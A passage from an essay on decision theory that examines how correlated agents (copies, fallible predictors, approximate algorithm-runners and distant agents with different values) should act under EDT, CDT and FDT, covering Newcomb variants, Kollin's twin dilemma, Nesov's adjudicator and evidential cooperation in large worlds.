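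None of this supplies an estimate of k. A reader of *Rationality of voting in elections* thinks that a few tens of hours of research could tell a voter roughly how likely she is to cast the deciding vote, whereas working out her correlation with various classes of voter seems hopeless. *The Evidentialist's Wager* argues that an altruist can act without settling which decision theory is right. Linked agents raise the stakes under EDT and leave them unchanged under CDT, so with enough of them she should follow EDT even if she thinks CDT much more likely to be correct. For example, suppose that voting loses her $20 according to CDT but gains $5,000 according to EDT, and that she gives EDT a probability of 1%. Voting is then worth

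0.01 × $5,000 − 0.99 × $20 = $30.20

The argument assumes that stakes under the two theories can be compared on one scale. It also relies on the $5,000 figure, which depends on how many people are linked to her.

### Members with different roles

Even exact copies may hold unequal positions. Suppose an experimenter copies an agent and has the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. A random draw makes one the guard and the other the inmate, and each learns her own role. The inmate gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. The guard's payoffs for the same four cases are each 1 higher.

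A critic used a game like this to argue that FDT doesn't recommend its own use. The roles can separate the players' choices, just as red and blue hats could separate the twins', and then both players defect and get 2 and 1. A policy of cooperating in either role would get them 3 and 2, so an agent who knew the game was coming would want to stop following FDT.

The critic argues that adding another computation to the graph, upstream of both players' outputs, doesn't help, because when the guard sets her own output, she changes neither this common source nor the inmate's output. But the critic agrees that the version of FDT that chooses whole policies solves the problem.

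This game is a mild case, because adding 1 to all of the guard's payoffs doesn't change how much she gains or loses by any choice. The two copies therefore face the same comparisons, and each could work out that the other does. Suppose instead that the guard gets 12 rather than 4 when she alone defects. The best policy is then for the guard to defect and the inmate to cooperate, which is worth (12 + 0)/2 = 6 on average, compared with 2.5 if both always cooperate. If an agent who follows this policy turns out to be the inmate, she cooperates and gets 0, although she would have got 1 if both had defected.

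If the copies want the same thing, such as money for one charity, she has no reason to complain. If she is selfish, the only argument for her sacrifice is that she would have favoured the policy before the draw. Such a judgement is fair to everyone under a condition Emmons and colleagues describe, in which the players choose their plans behind a "veil of ignorance" and each is equally likely to end up in any position. The choice is then symmetric even though the positions aren't. Their examples are writing laws and programming household robots. But someone who was always going to be the inmate never had an even chance of being the guard, so she would have to adopt the standpoint of a person who did.

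Hofstadter's superrationality avoids this difficulty only because his players have identical options and payoffs. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) tries to extend his reasoning to games without that symmetry, where assuming that all players will choose alike does not determine what any of them will do.

### Members with different aims

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers agents in parts of the universe too far apart to interact, who reason alike but value different things. Each can spend some resources on what the others value. If returns diminish, all may gain when each pursues a mixture of everyone's goals, so their situation is a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

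Treutlein uses Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium to describe how such agents could cooperate. This is a joint belief about what everyone will do, under which each player's expected act is best for her when she judges each act by what it indicates about the others' acts. Mutual cooperation qualifies in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player may believe that if she defected, the other would too. But in Treutlein's model, so does any outcome that leaves everyone better off than if each had pursued only her own goals. The members therefore still need some reason to expect the same compromise, and Treutlein lists as an open question whether "if I choose this compromise, the others probably will too" can be justified.

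One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Treutlein shows that some of the players may do better by leaving others out. In one example, players 1 and 2 can do a lot for each other and for player 3, who can do little for them.

| Arrangement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pursues her own goals | 3 | 3 | 3 |
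| All three adopt the bargaining solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Players 1 and 2 compromise without player 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Players 1 and 2 prefer to compromise with each other alone. This leaves player 3 no worse off than if there were no agreement, but in another of Treutlein's examples the excluded player does end up worse off. If all three players in that example pursue their own goals, they get 5, 5 and 15, because player 3 happens to benefit when the other two pursue theirs. An agreement among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, which leaves player 3 with 5. No outcome gives the pair 8 each and player 3 the 15 she would get without cooperation.

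Treutlein proves that a stable compromise exists in games where each player's payoff is the sum of what everyone contributes to it, provided the members of any breakaway group expect the least helpful response that the others could reasonably make. In the second example, this means player 3 can't count on her 15. The proof doesn't guarantee that the compromise is fair.

These examples show that whose choices are linked is a separate question from whose goals the players serve, though copies with a common goal never have to distinguish the two. All three players may run the same algorithm, and that algorithm may return "compromise with player 2" for player 1 and "compromise with player 1" for player 2. Player 3's choice is linked to theirs as closely as their choices are linked to each other, but players 1 and 2 do nothing for her. A link restricts which combinations of acts are possible,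 but the linked players still have to decide whose goals to serve.

### Nesov's adjudicator

Vladimir Nesov doubts that coordinating agents should look for a match between their whole decision algorithms. It is often unclear what an algorithm already knows and what it takes as input, and the best place to draw that line varies from one set of agents to another. He suggests that agents instead start from their shared knowledge of each other and use it to build a common procedure, which he calls an adjudicator.

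Suppose that agents P and Q can't communicate. On the usual account, each has to model the other, including the other's model of her. On Nesov's account, both consult a much simpler procedure, R, which contains only their common knowledge, and each lets R influence some of her acts. R computes a rule for all the positions in which an agent might consult it, and each agent applies the rule to her own position. The guard and the inmate, for instance, could both consult an adjudicator that contains the payoffs and takes the role as an input. Nesov compares adjudicators to laws, social norms and moral principles, which also govern only one aspect of many people's behaviour.

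This makes membership easier to establish. P and Q can differ in almost every respect, including their goals, as long as both run R and act on its answer. Neither has to simulate a mind as complicated as her own.

An objector asked why anyone should expect a large and complicated agent to act on R's answer, rather than laugh at those who waste their resources on it. Distant agents can't check what the other party has signed or done before going further, as people can when they deal with each other directly. Nesov replied that a small computation's result doesn't depend on who runs it, so even a powerful agent that runs R can't change R's answer.

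That argument shows that P and Q will get the same advice, but the objector wanted to know whether Q will follow it. In the objector's example, a predictor in a distant region will give $1 million to charity if an agent burns $1,000, and only $1,000 if she doesn't. Nesov says that an agent who knows this already has everything an adjudicator needs, and should burn the money. But the example assumes the knowledge that is so hard to get. The objector suggests that it might be available about agents that committed themselves while they were still small enough to understand. In that case, an observer has causal evidence of the commitment and can act on it.

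Nesov also says that an agent doesn't need to identify particular partners. R can reason about whole classes of agents and make its advice depend on how many are likely to take part. In the public-goods game, it could recommend contributing only if at least 20 players can be expected to contribute because of the recommendation. However, R then needs an estimate of that number, which must exclude any distant agent who runs R and reads the recommendation but keeps her money.

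## Partial control: imperfect copies and fallible predictors

A coalition either includes a player or leaves her out, but most links between real agents are matters of degree. A copying process may introduce small errors, a psychologist may guess people's choices only a little better than chance, and two colleagues may agree only most of the time. In such cases, an agent has at most partial control over what the other does, because her choice makes a matching one more likely but not certain.

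### How strong the link must be

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let q be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. An EDT agent cooperates when q exceeds 0.5005, the figure Lewis found for replicas. Suppose that the twin is perfectly linked to the agent with probability ℓ and is otherwise equally likely to cooperate or defect. Then

q = ℓ + (1 − ℓ)/2

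and q exceeds 0.5005 when ℓ exceeds 0.001. One chance in a thousand of a perfect link is enough, because the twin's cooperation is worth a thousand times what cooperating costs.

Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, measures the strength of a link between agents A and B as a difference:

d = P(B cooperates | A cooperates) − P(B cooperates | A defects)

In the twin case, d equals ℓ. If each player can pay $1 to send the other $10, A should pay when d is above 0.1. Hofstadter's game with his friends required a much stronger link. If an unlinked player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is better under his payoffs only when ℓ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

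Frequent agreement between two agents does not show that their choices are linked. Two strangers who each cooperate 95% of the time, independently of one another, will match in about 90% of their games, but d is zero because each would cooperate just as often whatever the other did.

Newcomb's problem works the same way. With a predictor who is right 75% of the time,

V(one-box) = 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000

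V(two-box) = 0.25 × $1,001,000 + 0.75 × $1,000 = $251,000

An EDT agent therefore still prefers one box by a wide margin. But Joe Carlsmith feels a stronger intuitive pull towards two boxes if the predictor is his long-dead great-grandfather, who left the boxes in the attic and was right 80% of the time. He feels this even though one-boxing then has an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000.

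The 75% accuracy must hold separately for people who take one box and people who take two. If three-quarters of the population take one box, a predictor who always guesses "one box" is also right 75% of the time. That predictor always fills box B, so everyone gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

### Splitting a fallible prediction into two cases

Nate Soares argues that fallible predictors raise no new question of principle, because any problem involving one divides into the same two cases as the hitchhiker's: the predictor either reasons correctly about the agent or may as well be guessing. A predictor that reasons correctly 95% of the time and otherwise guesses at random will be right 97.5% of the time. By the same method, a predictor that is right 75% of the time reasons correctly in half of all cases and guesses at random in the other half. One-boxing yields $999,000 more than two-boxing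 in the first half and $1,000 less in the second, so its average payoff is $499,000 higher ($750,000 against $251,000).

According to Soares, the rival theories all combine the cases in this way and agree about the guessing case, so anyone who disagrees with FDT about a fallible predictor must also disagree about a perfect one. This is a good answer to people who dismiss the subject because real predictors make mistakes, but not to Lewis, who was willing to defect against a perfect replica.

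The argument assumes that the two cases can be separated. Carlsmith pointed out that the first case can't simply be "the prediction is correct", because a guess may be correct by luck. It requires that the prediction would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. Soares agreed, and conceded that the two descriptions of a 97.5% predictor are interchangeable only in problems where the agent cares whether the predictor was right and not why.

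When an agent has two definite acts to choose from and the link is positive, the link can always be split mathematically into a perfect link some of the time and no link the rest. If a near-copy cooperates 60% of the time when she cooperates and 40% of the time when she defects, her expected payoffs are the same as with a twin who is perfectly linked a fifth of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. However, the near-copy may never be perfectly linked and may instead lean slightly her way every time. If she can randomise, the two descriptions may even give different results, since the dependence functions of Cooper and colleagues need not be straight lines.

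An FDT agent, unlike an EDT agent, has to consider how the correlation arises. If she is unsure whether the twin runs her algorithm, she can use the probability that it does as ℓ and cooperate when ℓ is above 0.001. If she is sure that the twin runs a slightly different algorithm, there may be no linked case to weight.

### Two approximations of one theory

Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, builds an example of this kind. Two agents both try to follow the same ideal theory, UDT, but neither can do all the calculations it requires. One might estimate expected utilities from random samples while the other relies on rules of thumb. Each does what the ideal theory recommends most of the time, and their errors are independent:

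ideal theory → first agent's approximation → first agent's act

ideal theory → second agent's approximation → second agent's act

Suppose the first agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act. Each approximation is right 90% of the time. The two approximations agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An agent who uses conditional probabilities values cooperating at $820,000 and defecting at $181,000, so she cooperates.

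An agent who uses logical counterfactuals, as FDT does, sets the output of her own approximation. No arrow leads from that output to the other agent's act, so she gives the act the same probability whatever she does. Cooperating is worth $500,000 to her and defecting $501,000, so she defects, as does the other agent. Soares and Levinstein wrote that an FDT agent would cooperate with someone running a close approximation of her algorithm, but Kollin finds no explanation of why a close approximation should be enough.

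The evidential agent loses her advantage if she has already worked out what the ideal theory recommends, because she then learns nothing more about the other agent from her own act. The correlation disappears, as it does in the tickle defence. If she approximates the theory poorly, she may also overlook the correlation altogether.

Kollin considers several ways to rescue the FDT agents, one of which is that they might happen to use exactly the same approximation. Kollin thinks this is too unlikely to help, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and such a small difference is enough to break the link. With a million dollars at stake, a probability of one in a thousand would be enough, and that isn't absurd for two programs from the same workshop. Most dilemmas would require a far higher probability.

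Perhaps the agents only approximate the theory in hard problems but follow it exactly in simple ones like the prisoner's dilemma. Kollin treats a decision theory as a table that lists an act for every situation, and objects that the agents would have to agree on exactly which situations are simple. If they classified even one situation differently, they would be computing different functions. This standard seems too strict. Soares distinguishes a person from the part of her that makes a given decision, which suggests that the agents need to share only the procedure for the problem they face. One reader of the essay similarly objected that the nodes in these graphs are practical constructions, which an agent may draw as finely or coarsely as she needs.

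Agents might also converge on an obvious way to approximate the theory. This would strengthen the correlation, but an FDT agent still needs an exact match, and an agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to achieve one.

The last repair is for each agent to reason as if she were setting the output of the ideal theory, which influences both agents' choices. This fails because each agent imagines that she is the ideal reasoner and that her opponent is an approximator who also imagines being the ideal reasoner. She expects such an opponent to believe that two ideal reasoners are playing, and therefore to cooperate. The opponent's act doesn't depend on hers, so she defects. Her opponent reasons the same way, so both defect.

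Kollin concludes only that people who want an updateless theory to cooperate reliably with similar opponents should prefer the evidential version. A defender of FDT could answer that subjunctive dependence was always meant to cover near-copies, but she would then have to explain how similar two algorithms must be for it to hold.

### When a small change in the predictor changes the advice

An objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* also depends on the lack of such an account. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that a predictor bases its predictions on nationality. The predictor does nothing like running the agent's algorithm, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most feasible prediction methods are like this. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate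 it.

Two-boxing is easy to defend with this predictor. A Scot who knows that it looks only at nationality also knows that box B is full, and she gets $1,001,000 by taking both. EDT also recommends taking both, because once she has taken her nationality into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box.

MacAskill's other cases are harder. Suppose that a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, inclines some people to take one box and also causes their box B to contain the million. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent examines the condition, sees that it will make someone take one box, and puts the million in box B. This looks like prediction, so FDT would presumably recommend taking one box. We can imagine a series of cases between these two, in which the agent understands less and less of what it is doing. A tiny change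 somewhere in the series must reverse FDT's advice, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small change could matter so much.

Abram Demski replies that every theory based on expected value has such switching points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a small change can reverse their ranking. CDT's advice may likewise switch when an agent becomes slightly more confident in one causal story than another.

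Demski is right that a switch in advice is harmless if the values change gradually. If the link has strength ℓ, one-boxing is better than two-boxing by

$1,000,000ℓ − $1,000

The advantage of one-boxing passes through zero when ℓ is 0.001, where the agent has no reason to prefer either act. But if a process either computes her function or doesn't, the advantage jumps from −$1,000 to $999,000 at some threshold. An agent who is unsure where the threshold lies can average over the possibilities, which smooths her calculation, but the theory still contains the jump unless dependence itself comes in degrees.

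Demski suggests how a prediction might depend partly on an agent's algorithm. Suppose a Scot takes two boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scottish children read. If her algorithm had returned "one box", those readers might also have chosen one box, and the statistics the predictor relies on would have been slightly different. The difference might well be too small to change the prediction. The example shows how dependence can come in intermediate degrees, but it doesn't provide a way to measure them.

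### Links that depend on the reasoner's beliefs

In these calculations, the strength of the link was given, but in practice an agent has to estimate it. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's code but can't work out in time what the other will do. Alice notices that the two programs have a similar structure, or that the same training process produced them, and becomes more confident that they will return the same answer. If she is an evidential reasoner, the strength of the link is how confident she is that their answers will match.

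Bob may look at the same code and reach a different estimate. In the game where each can pay $1 to send the other $10, Alice might put d at 0.2 and Bob at 0.05. She then pays and he doesn't, so she loses $1 and he gains $10.

Their estimates may not converge with experience. Estimates of ordinary mathematical claims do, because anyone can check what a program returns by running it. But Alice can check "if my program pays, Bob's will too" only if her program pays. Whichever act she chooses, her beliefs about the other act go untested. Two reasoners, even logical inductors, can therefore agree about all the mathematics they ever check and still disagree forever about how their choices are linked.

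This can prevent cooperation that both sides want. Suppose Alice considers committing to a certain way of dealing with Bob, but decides against it because she predicts that he would respond badly. Bob predicts that he would respond well, and waits for her to commit. Because she never does, neither prediction is tested. Talking may not help. If Alice announces that she will cooperate if Bob says "coconut", Bob learns for certain only that her program prints that sentence. He still has to judge what it would do if he said the word.

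The agents could occasionally try unlikely acts at random, which would supply some of the missing evidence. But a random defection may destroy existing cooperation.

Finnveden studies an easier situation, in which agents can get evidence that they would all interpret the same way. Alice, Bob and Carol may each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Their choices are connected by one-way links of strength 0.5: Alice's to Bob's, Bob's to Carol's, and Carol's to Alice's. One-way links can arise if each person has already seen what one neighbour did, because once Alice knows Carol's choice, her own gives her no further evidence about it.

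If Alice sends money to Bob, whom she can influence, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends it to Carol, who can influence her, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice. Each should therefore help the person who can influence them, not the person they can influence.

Now suppose each of them can pay $0.10 to learn whether a particular link is perfect or absent, and the two are equally likely.

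| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts from Bob | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send money to Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send it only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

If Alice avoids wasting money by paying only when she finds that she can influence Bob, Bob will probably pay only when he finds that he can influence Carol, and half the time he won't pay. Under the last policy, whenever Alice does influence Bob, he discovers this and sends her the $3. This result requires a fact about each link that the agents can discover. If Alice and Bob disagree only because they reason differently about untested possibilities, no such evidence is available.

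### An agent who simulates the predictor

Seeing a neighbour's choice removes a link to it, and deducing the choice can do the same. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, now known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate her, but it understands her decision theory and knows how much she can compute. She follows UDT and can fully simulate the predictor.

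The agent runs the simulation and learns the prediction. She then gives it a probability of 1 whichever act she considers, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better and she takes both. The predictor can foresee, without simulating anything, that an agent like her will do this, so it leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000. An agent with less computing power might have received the million.

A formal version, based on a model by Vladimir Slepnev, shows that computing power is only part of the problem. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs, but one uses the axioms of standard set theory and the other uses the weaker axioms of Peano arithmetic. Set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic never leads to a false conclusion.

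In the first case, the agent has the stronger axioms but searches only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor has the weaker axioms and no such limit. The agent can quickly prove, without knowing the prediction, that the predictor will fill the box if and only if she takes one box, so she takes one box and gets the million.

In the second case, the agent and the predictor swap methods. The agent has the longer search but the weaker axioms, which can't establish that the predictor's reasoning is sound, so she can't prove that taking one box would lead to a full box. She can still calculate what the predictor does by brute force, and whatever it does, taking both boxes pays more. She takes both, and the predictor correctly leaves box B empty.

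One reply is that an agent who has no proof that the predictor reasons soundly is right to take both boxes. That may excuse the agent in the second case, but it doesn't help Drescher's agent, who may be entirely confident that the predictor is accurate and still lose the million by calculating too far. Vladimir Nesov warned against thinking too much and suggested that she decide quickly, using only a small part of her resources. Slepnev thought this might lead to a good solution but did not know how to state it as a general rule. The agent would need to know when to stop without knowing what she would learn by continuing.

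### Weak links to very many agents

Treutlein's model of distant agents with different aims describes Caspar Oesterheld's idea of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which depends on uncertain links of this kind. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains a great many such agents who reason somewhat as humans do. Someone who gives some weight to these agents' values gets evidence that they give some weight to hers. According to Oesterheld, this could change what altruists should do. For example, someone who campaigns for her own values gets evidence that others are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

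Treutlein sorts these agents into types according to their values and circumstances. If there are n agents, the expected utility for an agent of type t is

u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) · u(t′, t)

where p(t′ | t) is her probability that any other agent is of type t′, and u(t′, t) is the value to her of what an agent of that type does. With a very large n, she can ignore the first term, which covers her own part of the universe. A compromise then benefits her type if

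Σ p(t′ | t) × (gain from type t′) > p(t | t) × (loss from type t's own concessions)

where the sum runs over the other types. The number of agents has dropped out. More distant agents means more partners who help her, but also more agents of her own type who make concessions. If she is certain that everyone else is of her type, she has nobody to trade with.

The gains also depend on how common she thinks the other types are. Suppose there are two types that an outsider would consider equally common, and each agent divides one unit of resources between the two types' goals. Spending x on a goal produces √x of value. Each type assigns probability p to any other agent being of the other type. The best symmetrical compromise is as follows.

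| p | Share each agent spends on the other type's goals | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

For small p, the gain is roughly proportional to p². An agent who thinks the other type is rare does less for that type's goals and expects fewer agents of that type to help her in return. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", following Stuart Armstrong, and finds that the gains fall more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

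Treutlein argues that the same probabilities can include doubts about whether others reason similarly. Weak links between agents' decisions therefore reduce the gains from a bargain unless they weaken every part of it equally. If an agent is certain that others of her own type will do as she does, but her link to other types has a strength of only 0.1, she has to count her type's concessions in full and only a tenth of what the other types would do for her.

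A weakly linked agent is more likely to influence somebody when there are many other agents. If she has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being linked to each of a billion agents, she is almost certain to be linked to about a million of them. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Many of the balls are almost certainly blue, although nobody can say which.

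This depends on the chances being independent. If the agent doubts that similar reasoning gives her any influence at all, the doubt is justified either in every case or in none. She then has a 99.9% chance of influencing nobody and a 0.1% chance of influencing everybody. The expected number of people she influences is the same, but acting on it now looks like betting on a long shot.

A causal decision theorist will reject ECL, and if Kollin is right, an FDT agent may have to reject it too, since distant strangers are unlikely to run exactly her algorithm. An evidential reasoner still has to decide what counts as cooperating. Agents in different circumstances have different options, and what one regards as doing nothing may look like a hostile act to another. Treutlein's bargaining model needs a "disagreement point", the outcome if there is no compromise, and it is unclear what that should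 be for agents who never negotiate. Supporters of ECL reply that everyone could make the same general commitment, to promote the combined values of all who make it. This would give very different agents a shared choice, although they would still have to settle how to combine the values.

Cooperation may also fail if a distant and far more capable agent has already worked out what humans do. It would then take human choices as fixed, just as an agent who has simulated the predictor takes the prediction as fixed, and would have no reason to offer anything in return. It might still cooperate if it chose its policy before learning this, but humans would have to judge whether such agents tend to do that.

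Other objections concern scale. An agent may have unforeseeable effects on strange civilisations that far outweigh the ones she intends, and it is unclear how to add up the benefits in an infinite universe. Supporters answer that these problems affect anyone who cares about a large universe. If acausal influence exists, the unforeseeable effects occur whether or not she considers them.

Oesterheld estimates that acting on ECL benefits his own values about as much as multiplying his resources by 1.5 to 5 would. This is a personal judgement, and it depends on how strongly his decisions correlate with those of agents whom nobody can observe.
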